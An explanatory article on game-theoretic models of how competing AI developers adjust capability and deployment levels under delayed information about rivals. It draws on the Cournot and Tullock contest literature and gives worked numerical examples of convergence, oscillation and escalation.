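# Strategic adjustment among AI developers with delayed information about rivals

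## The basic model: choices, responses and late information

Strategic adjustment means that competitors keep revising their choices as they learn about one another's. AI developers choose how advanced a system to build and how much of it to release. They learn about each other's choices late because a company can keep a finished system internal for some time before the public sees it. Much of the formal work on adjustment still starts from a nineteenth-century model by the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, in which two firms each set their output while watching the other's.

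The practical question is whether such rivals' choices converge, and to what. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, faced the question of whether he would support a pause that all his competitors were certain to join. He answered "I think so". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from this exchange and model two firms whose research raises the risk of a common disaster. Hassabis's answer assumes that he knows what every competitor would do. In practice, what a company should do depends on its rivals' current actions, but its information about them is mostly out of date.

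### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

In the model, each of n developers picks a *capability level*, x, a single number for how advanced its system will be. One number is a crude summary of a system that may be excellent at coding and poor at something else, but the model requires quantities that can be added and compared. Each developer's payoff, a number for how well it does, depends on its own level and its rivals' levels. A developer's *best response* is the level that gives it the highest payoff, given what it believes its rivals are choosing. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of levels in which each is a best response to the others, so no developer gains by changing its level alone.

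An example makes this less abstract. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies*, use the textbook version of Cournot's market, in which the price falls one for one as total output rises. Keep two firms, choose convenient numbers and read "output" as capability. A developer at level x, facing a rival at level y, then gets a payoff of

x × (2 − x − y).

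Raising x gives the developer more to sell but makes every unit worth less. These effects cancel where 2 − 2x − y = 0, so the best response to a rival's y is 1 − y/2. This falls from 1 when the rival chooses 0 to 1/2 when the rival chooses 1. The only level that is a best response to itself is 2/3, and each developer gets 4/9 when both choose it.

Both developers would do better if they held back at 1/2, where each would get 1/2. But the best response to 1/2 is 3/4, and a developer that moved there alone would get 9/16. Each therefore has an incentive to abandon mutual restraint, even if neither is reckless or badly informed.

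The *reaction slope*, b, is how much a developer's best response changes when one rival's level rises by one unit. In the example, b is −1/2. The *total reaction*, B, is how much the best response changes when every rival's level rises by one unit. With n developers, B is (n − 1)b. In a five-developer version of the same market, b is still −1/2 but B is −2, so if the four rivals each raise their level by 0.1, the fifth developer's best response falls by 0.2.

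Capability levels are *strategic substitutes* when b is negative, which means a developer wants to hold back when a rival advances. They are *strategic complements* when b is positive, which means the developer wants to advance too. The terms come from *Multimarket Oligopoly*, a 1985 article by Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer. A best response of 1/3 + y/2 would make the levels complements. The equilibrium is still 2/3, but the developer now raises its level when its rival does.

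AI developers' choices could plausibly be either substitutes or complements. A crowded market pushes towards substitutes, as does the tendency of a company that is hopelessly behind to become discouraged, which economists have studied in patent races. But if customers move to whichever system is best, a rival's advance can make catching up more valuable, which pushes towards complements. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume something like complements, but in percentage terms. One more step raises a firm's own profit by a percentage that grows, or at least doesn't shrink, as the rival's technology improves. They use percentages because the firm weighs that gain against the chance of losing all its future profits at once.

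The analysis is simplest when the payoff is *concave*, meaning that each further step in a developer's own level adds less than the one before. In the example, against a rival at 2/3, the payoff rises at a rate of 4/3 per unit of capability when the developer starts from zero, at half that rate at a level of 1/3, and not at all at 2/3. The payoff has one peak, which shifts smoothly as the rival's level changes. A *several-peaked payoff* has two or more local maxima. For example, a developer might do well with a modest, cheap product, badly at intermediate levels, and well again with a system strong enough to speed up its own research. A small move by a rival can then change which peak is higher, making the best response jump from one to the other, and a reaction slope cannot describe that jump.

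### The adjustment rule

An equilibrium is a resting place, and the definition leaves open how anybody gets there. *Best-response adjustment* is the simplest account. In each period (a training run, say, or a release cycle) every developer looks at its rivals' last observed levels and moves to its best response, or part of the way. In words, the next level equals (1 − m) times the developer's own present level, plus m times its best response to the rivals' levels of k periods ago. In symbols, for developer i in period t:

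xᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − m) · xᵢ(t) + m · BRᵢ(x₋ᵢ(t − k))

BRᵢ is developer i's best response, and x₋ᵢ denotes the levels of all the other developers. The *adjustment share*, m, is the fraction of the distance to its best response that the developer covers in one period. The *information lag*, k, is how many periods out of date its knowledge of the other developers' levels is. Even when k = 0, that knowledge is one period old by the time the new level takes effect, so k counts only the delay beyond that one period.

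If both developers in the example start at zero, with m = 1 and k = 0, each sees an idle rival and jumps to 1. Each then sees a rival at 1 and drops to 1/2. The levels continue to 3/4, 5/8 and 11/16, alternating above and below 2/3 by smaller and smaller amounts. With m = 1/2, the levels instead rise steadily toward 2/3, through 0.5, 0.625 and 0.656. With m = 1 and information one period older (k = 1), the levels are 1, 1, 1/2, 1/2, 3/4, 3/4. Each value appears twice, so the levels take twice as long to approach 2/3. This fits a general result in *The Effects of Delays on the Stability and Rate of Convergence to Equilibrium of Oligopolies* (Russell, Rickard and Howroyd, 1986) that information delays do not affect stability in models with separate periods, but may slow convergence.

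Economists have studied each part of the rule, usually for ordinary firms. *Stability of Cournot duopoly games with isoelastic demands and quadratic costs* (2021) calls a firm "adaptive" if it mixes its own last output with its best response. In *Dynamics of a discrete-time mixed oligopoly Cournot-type model with three time delays* (Culda, Kaslik and Neamtu, 2023), private firms respond to one another's outputs from several periods earlier. Without the state-owned firm in that market, their equation is the rule above with m = 1. The published model closest to the full rule is probably the one in Cánovas's *On the delayed Cournot-Theocharis oligopoly model under adaptive expectations* (2023), where adaptive firms receive information about competitors only after a delay.

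The rule has all developers move at once, which can keep them from reaching equilibrium. If three developers in the example market all start at 0, each jumps to 1, then finds two rivals at 1 and retreats to 0, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. If they move in turn instead, the first goes to 1, the second sees this and goes to 1/2, and the third goes to 1/4. As the rounds continue, all three approach their equilibrium of 1/2. Liu and colleagues note that firms that take turns in Cournot's game end up at the equilibrium. AI companies neither all move at once nor take turns, so their case lies somewhere in between.

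### Three delays

A developer can be late in learning what a rival is doing, late in acting on what it learns, or late in releasing what it has built. People tend to call all of these delays "lag", but they have different effects.

The information lag k applies only to what a developer knows about its rivals, and it need not be fixed. In *Racing to Ruin*, there is a random delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped, and better monitoring shortens the average delay.

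Developers act late because hiring people, securing chips and finishing a training run take time. Suppose a developer works out its target today and reaches it d periods later. With m = 1, this is equivalent to an information lag that is d periods longer, since the level it reaches is based on information of that age. The equivalence fails if the developer instead fixes the size of its *step* in advance and takes the step later, because its own level has changed by then and the step may no longer fit. Guerrini, Matsumoto and Szidarovszky (2018), in *Delay Cournot Duopoly Models Revisited*, study equations of this form in continuous time. They use "implementation delay" to mean that a firm works from old figures about its own output, rather than that it acts late. In their two-firm model, old figures about the competitor alone do not cause instability, but old figures about the firm itself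 can.

The *deployment lag*, L, is the time between reaching a capability internally and revealing it by release. It is central to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which cites work by the evaluation organisation METR on the gap between internal and public systems. In the paper's model, a firm knows its own current progress but sees its rival's only as it stood L units of time ago. Profits and risk also come from released systems, so a long deployment lag both hides an advance and delays its rewards, while an information lag only hides it. If rivals can learn of an advance only through its release, a deployment lag of L creates an information lag of L. But an outside evaluator who works inside the company and reports on unreleased systems could shorten the information lag without changing any release dates.

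### Built capability and deployment

A developer cannot undo building a system the way Cournot's firms can cut their output the year after making too much. Fudenberg and Koh model capability as the running total of all past development, so a pause leaves it unchanged. Capability never falls in either *Cooperating against Catastrophe* or *Racing to Ruin*, but a firm can pause and later resume in the first model, whereas a firm that stops in the second cannot restart.

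Unlike capability, the *deployment level*, meaning how much of its capability a developer releases or uses, can fall, because a company can restrict access to a system or withdraw it. The adjustment rule therefore suits deployment as it stands. For capability, the rule needs a ratchet that sets the next level to the rule's result or the present level, whichever is higher.

The ratchet can leave both developers worse off. In the earlier example, two developers start at zero and jump straight to 1. If x is deployment, both then come down to 1/2. If x is capability and the payoff depends on it directly, neither can come down, so both stay at 1 and get a payoff of 1 × (2 − 1 − 1) = 0, instead of the 4/9 they would get at the equilibrium. With m = 1/2, the same developers never overshoot, so the ratchet has no effect. Overreaction that would be temporary in an ordinary market can therefore be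 permanent here, unless the developers are willing to leave part of what they have built unused.

### Short-sighted and forward-looking developers

Best-response adjustment is a simple rule in which a developer responds to its rivals' last observed choices. It assumes that the rivals are still making those choices and will keep making them whatever it does. Economists call this "naive expectations", and Agiza and Elsadany (2003), in *Nonlinear dynamics in the Cournot duopoly game with heterogeneous players*, trace it to Cournot, whose firms expect a rival to repeat its present output. Away from equilibrium, this expectation is repeatedly wrong. In the first run above, each developer plans for a rival at 1 but the rival chooses 1/2, then it plans for 1/2 but the rival chooses 3/4.

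Even if a real company noticed the pattern, this would help it less than one might expect. Puu (2006) examined a simple oligopoly in which naive firms fall into a two-period cycle. When the firms learn a cycle and plan around it, the actual cycle becomes twice as long, and their forecasts are wrong again.

A developer can also correct one of the two assumptions and keep the other. In *Seeking Nash Equilibrium in Non-cooperative Quadratic Games Under Delayed Information Exchange* (Jiang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), each player uses its delayed information to estimate the others' current choices and best-responds to that estimate. The player no longer treats old information as current, but it still ignores how the others will react to its own move. Fudenberg and Koh isolate this second error in *Racing to Ruin*. Their firm knows exactly how far its rival has advanced but assumes the rival will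 stay there. At every moment, the firm compares the percentage by which a little more development would raise its future profits with the *hazard*, the rate at which disaster arrives per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. It stops developing when the hazard reaches the percentage gain. Because the rival is also advancing, the firm overestimates its future profits until it stops.

A forward-looking developer chooses a plan by considering how its rivals will respond to each step. In *Racing to Ruin*, if firms see each other's stops immediately and each knows the other is rational, they never push the technology further than the mistaken firm would. A firm that stops at that point knows its rival will see this and then want to stop too.

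Foresight can make a developer more aggressive if its advance causes its rival to back off. In the small example, suppose one developer commits to a level x first, knowing that its rival will see the choice and answer with 1 − x/2. The first developer's payoff becomes x × (1 − x/2), which peaks at x = 1, well above the equilibrium of 2/3. The rival retreats to 1/2, and the payoffs are 1/2 for the leader and 1/4 for the rival. The leader's advance is more convincing when it builds a capability that it cannot unbuild. In the disaster model, one developer's stop leads the other to stop, so foresight makes developers more careful.

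In models with a safety benchmark, *racing* means developing at full speed and *pacing* means advancing no faster than safety work does. Whether a forward-looking firm races or paces depends largely on what it expects the other firm to do next.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

Theorems about the adjustment rule establish whether the levels settle for given values of m, B and k. They are as certain as anything on this subject, but they cannot show that a company follows the rule. Equilibrium models drop the rule and identify which patterns of conduct would persist if every firm anticipated the others. They explain why pacing could or could not last, but are weaker at predicting which pattern will occur. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, for example, racing and pacing are both equilibria in a middle range of risk. Estimating magnitudes requires calibrated and simulated models,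 whose results can be no better than the numbers put into them.

Experiments can test whether people behave as the theory assumes. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's earlier choices and to their own position in the race, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. This is decent evidence that people react to rivals as the rule requires, but it is not enough to estimate the reaction slope of a company with a board, investors and a data centre to pay for.

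The conduct of the AI companies themselves is the most direct evidence on this question, but it is also the hardest to interpret. A company that speeds up after a rival's release may be responding to the release, or both companies may have sped up because they received the same new chips in the same quarter. Outsiders can see release dates but not payoffs, and usually not internal capability levels.

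## Theorems on repeated best responses

When every developer knows what its rivals chose last period (k = 0), adjustment settles if the developers do not react too strongly to one another. In the easy case of Cournot's two firms, the path in the example market is 0, 1, 1/2 and 3/4, which differs from the equilibrium of 2/3 by −2/3, +1/3, −1/6 and +1/12. Each firm's choice is half as far from equilibrium as its rival's was the period before, and on the opposite side, so the error halves and changes sign every period.

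### Adding rivals

In 1960 the economist Reghinos Theocharis showed that this good behaviour depends on there being only two firms. Cánovas, Puu and Ruíz, in *The Cournot-Theocharis Problem Reconsidered*, go through his argument, which needs only a few lines of algebra. Let eᵢ be developer i's distance from its equilibrium level, and let E be the sum of these distances over all n developers. With a reaction slope of −1/2 and full adjustment (m = 1), each developer's next distance is minus half the sum of its rivals' distances:

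next eᵢ = −½ · (E − eᵢ)

Subtracting the same equation for some other developer removes E and leaves half of the old difference between the two. Developers that start at different distances therefore become more alike. Adding up the equations for all n developers gives

next E = −½ · (n − 1) · E

Each period multiplies the total error by −1/2 with two developers, by −1 with three and by −3/2 with four. So two developers converge, three keep overshooting by the same amount, and four or more overshoot by more each period.

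The same steps work for any reaction slope b. Each period multiplies the differences by −b and the total by (n − 1)b, which is the total reaction B. Since B is at least as large as b in absolute value, identical developers settle if B lies between −1 and 1. If best responses are curved, b is the slope at the equilibrium, and the test covers only small disturbances around it. Cánovas and his co-authors point out that the Swedish economist Tord Palander published this more general test in 1939, two decades before Theocharis.

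Developers' levels cannot keep moving further from equilibrium, because no developer can choose less than zero. Suppose four developers start at 0.41 each, just above their equilibrium of 0.4. Their next levels are 0.385, 0.4225 and 0.366, and the swings keep growing until all four drop to zero in the eleventh period. From then on they alternate between 1 and 0, as three developers do when they start from zero. For five or more identical firms, Cánovas and colleagues prove that almost every starting point leads to this cycle. The exceptions are those where total output already equals the equilibrium total. Liu and colleagues allow firms to have different costs and prove that, with a straight-line price, simultaneous best responses always end either at an equilibrium or in a cycle of exactly two periods.

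Differences between developers can also help their choices converge. If two developers have reaction slopes of −3/2 and −1/2, an error by either one returns to it after two periods, multiplied by 3/4, the product of the slopes. The error shrinks even though one developer overreacts. *Local stability of the Cournot solution with increasing heterogeneous competitors* (2015) makes the related point that, when firms follow different decision rules, adding competitors may widen the range of conditions under which the equilibrium is stable.

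### Fisher's reply

Theocharis's firms all flood the market one year and shut down the next, which would be strange in a real industry. They do this because they move all the way to their best response and because their costs do not limit the size of the move. The economist Franklin Fisher addressed both assumptions in a reply published in 1961.

If developers cover a share m of the distance to their best responses, each period multiplies the total error by 1 − m + mB. For the four developers above, B is −3/2. With m = 1/2 the multiplier is −1/4, so the levels go from 0.41 to 0.3975 and then to 0.4006. In general, when B is negative, the total settles if m is below 2/(1 − B). In the example market this ceiling is 4/(n + 1), which is 0.8 for four developers and about 0.36 for ten, so larger groups of developers have to adjust in smaller steps to settle. Older information would lower the ceiling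 further where B is below −1.

Partial adjustment stabilizes the total, but it can't stabilize the differences between developers if b is below −1. With two developers, b = −3/2 and m = 1/2, the error in the total shrinks to a quarter of its size each period, but the gap between the developers grows by a quarter because whichever is ahead advances as the other retreats. They end up at unequal levels, and one may be driven out.

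Fisher's other remedy was rising costs. *Dynamics and Stability in Retail Competition* (Villena and Araneda, 2018) adds a cost of d times the square of a firm's output, so that each extra unit costs more than the one before. The reaction slope changes from −1/2 to −1/(2(1 + d)), because a developer that finds further expansion increasingly expensive responds less when a rival leaves room for it. Even with full adjustment, n firms settle if d is greater than (n − 3)/2, so four developers need d above 1/2. At d = 1 their total reaction is −3/4, safely within the stability limit of −1.

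The required d keeps rising with n, so any fixed cost curve still leads to instability once there are enough firms. Puu (2008), in *On the stability of Cournot equilibrium when the number of competitors increases*, thinks the problem is that Theocharis's model adds firms with constant unit costs, each of which could grow without limit. Puu instead gives each firm a capacity limit and shrinks the limits as the number of firms grows, and the instability does not appear. For AI, Theocharis's result would carry over directly only if each new developer arrived with a full-sized data centre of its own, rather than taking its chips from a fixed supply.

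### A contest for a prize

Cournot's market has a price that falls as everyone produces more. Developers may instead be fighting over something of roughly fixed value, such as a set of customers who will buy from somebody. The usual model is a contest introduced by the economist Gordon Tullock, in which each competitor's share of a prize V equals its share of total effort. If x is effort, for example this period's spending on computing power, the payoff is

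V · x/(x + S) − x

where S is the rivals' total effort. A little more effort stops paying when V · S/(x + S)² = 1, so the best response is √(V·S) − S, or zero once S exceeds V. This curve first rises and then falls. While the rivals' total is below V/4, more effort from them makes a developer want to work harder. Above V/4 it makes the developer want to hold back.

At the equilibrium, each of n developers puts in V(n − 1)/n². The total is V(n − 1)/n, so two developers use up half of the prize between them and five use up four-fifths. The slope of the best response is ½·√(V/S) − 1. At equilibrium √(V/S) equals n/(n − 1), which gives a reaction slope of −(n − 2)/(2(n − 1)). Multiplying by the n − 1 rivals gives

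B = −(n − 2)/2

The same number appears in Puu's article for a market where consumers spend a fixed sum whatever the price, which is mathematically the same game. Two or three developers therefore settle when all of them adjust fully and simultaneously, four are on the boundary, and five or more do not settle. With partial adjustment, the upper limit on m is 4/n.

| Developers | B in the example market | Adjustment share that settles | B in the contest | Adjustment share that settles |
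|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1/2 | any | 0 | any |
| 3 | −1 | below 1 | −1/2 | any |
| 4 | −3/2 | below 0.80 | −1 | below 1 |
| 5 | −2 | below 0.67 | −3/2 | below 0.80 |
| 10 | −9/2 | below 0.36 | −4 | below 0.40 |

Five developers competing for a prize of 1 have an equilibrium effort of 0.16 each. If all five start at 0.17, their next efforts are 0.145, 0.182, 0.125, 0.207, 0.082, 0.245 and 0.010. The effort after that, 0.162, is close to equilibrium only by coincidence, and the swings then grow again.

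Convergence in the contest is easier to guarantee when developers move one at a time. Ghosh and Goldberg (2023), in *Best-Response Dynamics in Lottery Contests*, prove that identical players then approach the equilibrium. If the next mover is chosen uniformly at random, the number of moves needed grows only a little faster than the number of players. Ghosh (2023), in *Best-Response Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs*, extends the convergence result to convex costs and to any order in which every player keeps getting turns.

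Both results require the players to be alike. Ghosh and Goldberg give an example with a prize of 1 in which a weak player pays 1 per unit of effort and a strong player pays 4/25. When both exert effort 1/4, the strong player's best response is to raise its effort to 1. The weak player then can't profit from any effort and quits. With no opposition, the strong player drops back to 1/4, the weak player returns at 1/4, and the cycle repeats. So even with only two players taking turns, a leader that drives out its rival and then reduces its effort can keep a contest from ever settling.

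One step of that cycle looks artificial. A player has no best response to a rival who makes zero effort, because any positive effort wins the whole prize and a smaller one is always better. The model therefore has to assume some fixed effort for an unopposed player, here 1/4. But Ghosh and Goldberg also construct cycles in which this effort is tiny, and Ghosh finds one, with rising costs, where nobody ever has to respond to a rival at zero. For a cycle to occur, the players' costs need to be very unequal. In Ghosh and Goldberg's simulations, the players settled whenever the stronger one's cost was more than 4/25 of the weaker one's, although Ghosh and Goldberg did not prove that this always happens.

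This obstacle disappears if players move gradually. *Continuous-Time Best-Response and Related Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg, 2024) lets all players move continuously towards their best responses, at a speed proportional to the remaining distance. A player's regret is the payoff it could gain by switching to its best response at once. The paper shows that the players' total regret shrinks by at least 63 per cent per unit of time, for any number of players and any differences in cost. The result also holds for small separate steps if every player must put in some minimum effort, but the steps have to shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n, which matches the ceiling of 4/n above.

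Companies that hire staff and buy equipment over many months arguably adjust more gradually than in sudden jumps. But the proof assumes that every player adjusts at the same proportional speed. Elkind and colleagues warn that convergence may fail if relative speeds change arbitrarily over time, and they leave open the case where players have different but constant speeds. Rival AI developers could easily adjust at different speeds.

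### Contraction

Most of these results follow from two general arguments. The simpler one applies when the absolute values of each developer's reaction slopes to its rivals add up to at most some fixed number below 1, whatever its rivals choose. If that number is 0.9 and no developer starts more than 1 away from equilibrium, then none is more than 0.9 away after one period, 0.81 after two, and 0.1 after 22. Mathematicians call such a process a *contraction*.

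The argument also shows that there is only one equilibrium. If there were two, best responses would have to bring them closer together, but by definition they leave each equilibrium unchanged. The developers can differ, and some can race after a rival's advance while others hold back. But the bound has to hold everywhere, so contraction fails for the contest, even with two or three developers, because the best response becomes arbitrarily steep as the rivals' effort approaches zero. Elkind and colleagues had to track regret instead.

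In the two-firm market, developers could reach the equilibrium by reasoning alone. Neither would choose more than 1, the best response to an idle rival. Knowing this, neither would choose less than 1/2, and knowing that, neither would choose more than 3/4. These limits match the values on the adjustment path and converge to 2/3. With three firms, the same reasoning rules out nothing more after the first step. If each of two rivals might choose anything from 0 to 1, every level in that range remains a sensible choice for the third.

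### Potential games

The other argument covers some cases where reactions are too strong for contraction. In a *potential game*, there is one function that changes by exactly as much as a developer's own payoff whenever that developer alone changes its level. For the example market the function is

P = 2 · (sum of all levels) − (sum of their squares) − (sum of the products of all pairs)

The terms of P that contain developer i's level are 2xᵢ − xᵢ² − xᵢ · S, which is also i's payoff. So when one developer moves to its best response, P rises by the amount that developer gains. If developers take turns, P never falls. P has a single peak, at the equilibrium, and the developers move towards it even though each maximizes only its own payoff.

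With three developers starting at zero, P is 0. It rises to 1 when the first developer moves, to 1.25 when the second moves and to 1.3125 when the third moves, and further rounds bring it towards its peak of 1.5. If all three jump to 1 together instead, P is 6 − 3 − 3 = 0. Each developer expected to gain by moving, and would have gained if the others had stayed at zero. This is why the same three developers can settle when they take turns but oscillate forever when they all move at once.

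As in the two-firm market, the developers would all do better than at the peak of P if they held back together.

The economist Christian Ewerhart discovered that contests between identical players have a weaker version of the same property. For a prize of 1, take one-third of the cube of total effort and subtract the products of all pairs of efforts. With rivals' efforts fixed, this function is lowest when the square of total effort equals the rivals' combined effort, which is also the condition for a player's best response. So if players take turns and each moves all the way to its best response, every change in effort lowers the function. Ghosh and Goldberg use a function of this kind to show how quickly the process ends. The construction fails when costs are unequal. No other function could work for every such contest, because the players in Ghosh's cycle return to their starting efforts,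 and a function that fell with each move could not return to its starting value.

All of this assumes that developers know their own payoffs. Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar (2021), in *Multi-agent Bayesian Learning with Best Response Dynamics*, study players who must learn a feature of the game, such as the state of demand, from the results of their own choices. If their best responses would converge under any fixed belief about that feature, they also converge, with probability one, while the belief is still changing. But they may converge to the wrong choices, because once everyone has stopped adjusting, nobody sees what other choices would have produced, and a mistaken belief about them can persist indefinitely. Developers that had all settled on racing could be wrong about what pacing would have earned them and never find out.

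### Complements and escalation

So far, best responses have failed to converge because B was below −1, which makes developers overshoot in alternating directions. When B is above 1, each error causes a larger one in the same direction. Suppose five developers have an equilibrium at 1, and each raises its best response by 0.3 for every unit by which any one rival advances. Each reacts only weakly to any one rival, but with four rivals B is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. If all five start at 1.1, they move to 1.12, 1.144 and 1.173, and the distance from equilibrium grows by a fifth each period. If money and chips limit each developer to a level of 10, they all reach it after 25 periods and stay there, because each would still like to go higher but can't.

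Moving cautiously doesn't prevent this. Each period multiplies the error by 1 + m(B − 1), which is above 1 for any positive m. With m = 1/2, the five developers take 48 periods instead of 25 to reach the same limit. Fisher's first remedy, which works against overshooting, therefore only slows the error's growth here. Rising costs can still help, since they lower B.

If the five had started at 0.9, they would have spiralled down to zero instead. The equilibrium at 1 is a tipping point, so a small move by one developer is enough to decide which way the others go. If capability can't be unbuilt, they can only move upward. From 0.9 the developers would want to retreat to 0.88, but since they can't, they would stay at 0.9. This ratchet also prevents the alternating swings that come with substitutes, but it doesn't prevent escalation.

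With strategic complements, if all developers start at the lowest possible level, their first moves can only be upward, and the best responses to higher levels are at least as high as before. The levels therefore never fall, and because resources are limited, they settle at the lowest equilibrium. This holds even if all developers move at once and, with some care about ties, even if payoffs have several peaks. If B stays above 1 all the way up, that equilibrium may be at the resource limit.

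In the two-developer contest with a prize of 1, a developer facing a rival at an effort of 0.01 has a reaction slope of 4, far outside the range that guarantees convergence. Yet both efforts rise from 0.01 to 0.09, then to 0.21 and 0.248, and settle at 0.25, where the slope is zero. A strong response to a rival's early progress is therefore weak evidence of an endless race. The outcome depends on whether the response is still strong when both developers are far along. The theorems take the strength of that response as given, so a calibrated model has to supply its sign and size.

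## What older information does to adjustment

Late information cannot move an equilibrium, because developers that have stopped moving look the same today as they did a year ago. But it can affect whether they ever get there. Suppose all n developers are identical and start at the same distance from equilibrium, e. With an information lag of k periods, the adjustment rule gives

e(t + 1) = (1 − m) · e(t) + m · B · e(t − k)

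The first term is the part of a developer's own error that it leaves uncorrected. The second is its reaction to its rivals' error k periods ago. Gaps between developers follow the same equation with −b in place of B. In the examples below the gaps close, so whether the levels settle depends on B.

### Full adjustment

If developers move all the way to their best responses (m = 1), the first term disappears and each error is B times the error k + 1 periods earlier. The process then splits into k + 1 sequences that do not affect one another. With k = 3, the level in period 12 depends on the levels in periods 4 and 8 but not on the level in period 5. Each sequence behaves as it would without a lag, except that each step takes four periods instead of one. In the two-developer market, where B is −1/2, the error takes 7 periods to fall below 1 per cent of its starting size when k = 0 and 25 periods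 when k = 3.

A lag slows divergence in the same way. With four developers B is −3/2, so the error grows by half every period without a lag and by half every four periods with k = 3. All four stay put for four periods, jump, and stay put again. Somebody who watched them for three periods could easily conclude they had settled.

The equation that Culda and colleagues derive for private firms alone also has this property. It includes a measure, δ, of how closely the firms' products compete, which lies between 0 and 1. The reaction slope is −δ/2, and n firms settle when (n − 1)δ is below 2, whatever the lag. At δ = 0.4, five firms settle and six are on the boundary. So if developers moved this abruptly, making their products less alike could stop the swings, but newer information about rivals could not.

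### Weak reactions are safe at any lag

If B lies between −1 and 1, no lag can prevent convergence, even with partial adjustment, because the contraction argument still applies. Suppose B is −0.8, m is 1/2, and no error in the last k + 1 periods was larger than 1. The next error is then at most 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. The same limit holds for each error after that, so after k + 1 periods every error that affects later adjustment is at most 0.9. A longer lag only makes each such reduction take longer.

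This argument doesn't require the lag to be constant or the same for every developer. *Chaotic relaxation* (Chazan and Miranker, 1969) proves the general theorem in computing, for machines that solve a set of linear equations together, each using the values it last received from the others, even if those values are out of date. Such a process converges under every schedule of updates and bounded delays if and only if it would still converge with every reaction replaced by its absolute value. For identical developers, this means that B must lie strictly between −1 and 1. The earlier pair with slopes of −3/2 and −1/2 also meets this condition, since the product of the absolute slopes is 3/4.

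The "only if" part means that when B is −1 or below, at least one schedule of moves and delays prevents convergence. Other schedules may still allow it. In the example market, three developers converge if they take turns.

Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis later worked out versions for curved best responses. The central idea is a series of shrinking ranges, like those two developers could use to reason their way to equilibrium: 0 to 1, then 1/2 to 1, then 1/2 to 3/4. Figures from the first range may keep circulating after both developers have left it. Once both have discarded those figures, every revision lands in the third range, and the process repeats with the next range.

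This requires every developer to keep revising and eventually to drop each old observation. A company that relied forever on one estimate of a rival's secret programme would break the second condition.

### Escalation takes longer but still happens

When B is above 1, similar reasoning shows that the developers keep moving away from equilibrium, however old their information is. Suppose B is 1.2, m is 1/2, and every developer has been at least 1 above equilibrium for the last k + 1 periods. Each developer's next error is then at least 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.1. After k + 1 periods, every error that affects the next one is at least 1.1, so the same calculation applies again and the errors keep growing.

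Developers move more slowly when their information is older. With full adjustment, the five developers that escalated from 1.1 to their resource limit of 10 in 25 periods need 97 if k = 3. Secrecy can therefore slow a race of this kind considerably, but only if developers treat old figures as current. If they assume that their rivals have kept advancing unseen, much of the slowdown may disappear.

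### When the lag decides

The remaining case is B below −1, where developers overreact in alternating directions unless they adjust only partially. Partial adjustment works because a developer makes, for example, half of its move, then sees how its rivals have changed before deciding whether to move further. With old information, it keeps moving towards a target that its rivals' moves have already made obsolete.

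Take four developers in the example market, with b = −1/2, B = −3/2 and m = 1/2. The equation becomes

e(t + 1) = 0.5 · e(t) − 0.75 · e(t − k)

With k = 0 the error shrinks by three-quarters every period. With k = 1 the error's swings shrink by about 13 per cent a period, and with k = 2 by only about 1 per cent. With k = 3 they grow by about 2 per cent a period. In that last case, if all four developers have been at 0.41, just above their equilibrium of 0.4, they fall to 0.387 in period 4, rise to 0.416 in period 8, fall to 0.384 in period 13 and reach 0.418 in period 17.

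The swings eventually stop growing because every best response lies between 0 and 1. Starting from zero, the same four developers end up moving between less than 0.1 and more than 0.75, peaking every nine or ten periods. *An analysis of the complex dynamic behaviour of nonlinear oligopoly models* (1996) examines markets like this, which cannot settle but whose swings stay bounded because firms' responses are curved or limited. In its models, lags in production and information move the market from rest into cycles.

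Overreaction without a lag is easy to recognize because it reverses direction every period. With k = 3, developers expand for four or five periods in a row and then retreat for about as long. An observer halfway through the expansion might mistake it for a lasting trend or for evidence of strategic complements, although every developer in the example wants to hold back when its rivals advance.

With k = 1, the adjustment share must be below −1/B. For longer lags, the limit is the share at which the swings neither grow nor shrink. The limits for the example market are as follows.

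| Developers | B | Highest m, k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −3/2 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| 5 | −2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 10 | −9/2 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

In this market, two developers settle whatever share of the distance they adjust by and however old their information is. Three also settle at any lag if they adjust by less than the full distance. The age of the information affects whether developers settle only when there are at least four of them.

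Real companies do not move in neat periods, so it helps to have a version in continuous time. Let a developer's *adjustment time* be the time it would need to close about 63 per cent of the distance to a fixed target. If adjustment times are the unit and τ is the information lag, the error changes at the rate

de/dt = −e(t) + B · e(t − τ)

At the boundary between shrinking and growing, the error is a steady wave. Putting a wave of frequency ω into the equation gives two conditions, cos(ωτ) = 1/B and ω² = B² − 1. The longest lag at which the levels still settle is therefore

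arccos(1/B) / √(B² − 1)

At B = −1.5, the limit is about 2.06 adjustment times. If each of the four developers has an adjustment time of six months, they can cope with information up to about a year old. For ten developers, the limit is 0.41 adjustment times, or about two and a half months. As B rises towards −1, the limit grows without bound.

The lag and the adjustment time affect stability only through their ratio, so slower adjustment can compensate for older information. A regulator that could not speed up disclosure could get the same stability by slowing the developers' responses. If B is above 1, neither faster disclosure nor slower responses will produce stability.

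### What the delayed Cournot models prove

*Cournot oligopoly models with time delays* (Howroyd and Russell, 1984) compares a market where firms have old figures for everything, including their own output, with one where only the figures for rivals are old. It proves that delays beyond a certain length can destabilize the first market but don't affect the stability of the second. Guerrini and colleagues restate a version of this result that assumes each firm's total reaction is below 1 in absolute value. Under that assumption, the argument above shows that any lag is harmless.

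Guerrini and colleagues also show that when two firms have out-of-date figures for each other, only the sum of the two lags affects the dynamics. An error by one firm returns to it only after passing through both lags. Lags of one month and five months are therefore no better or worse for stability than two lags of three months.

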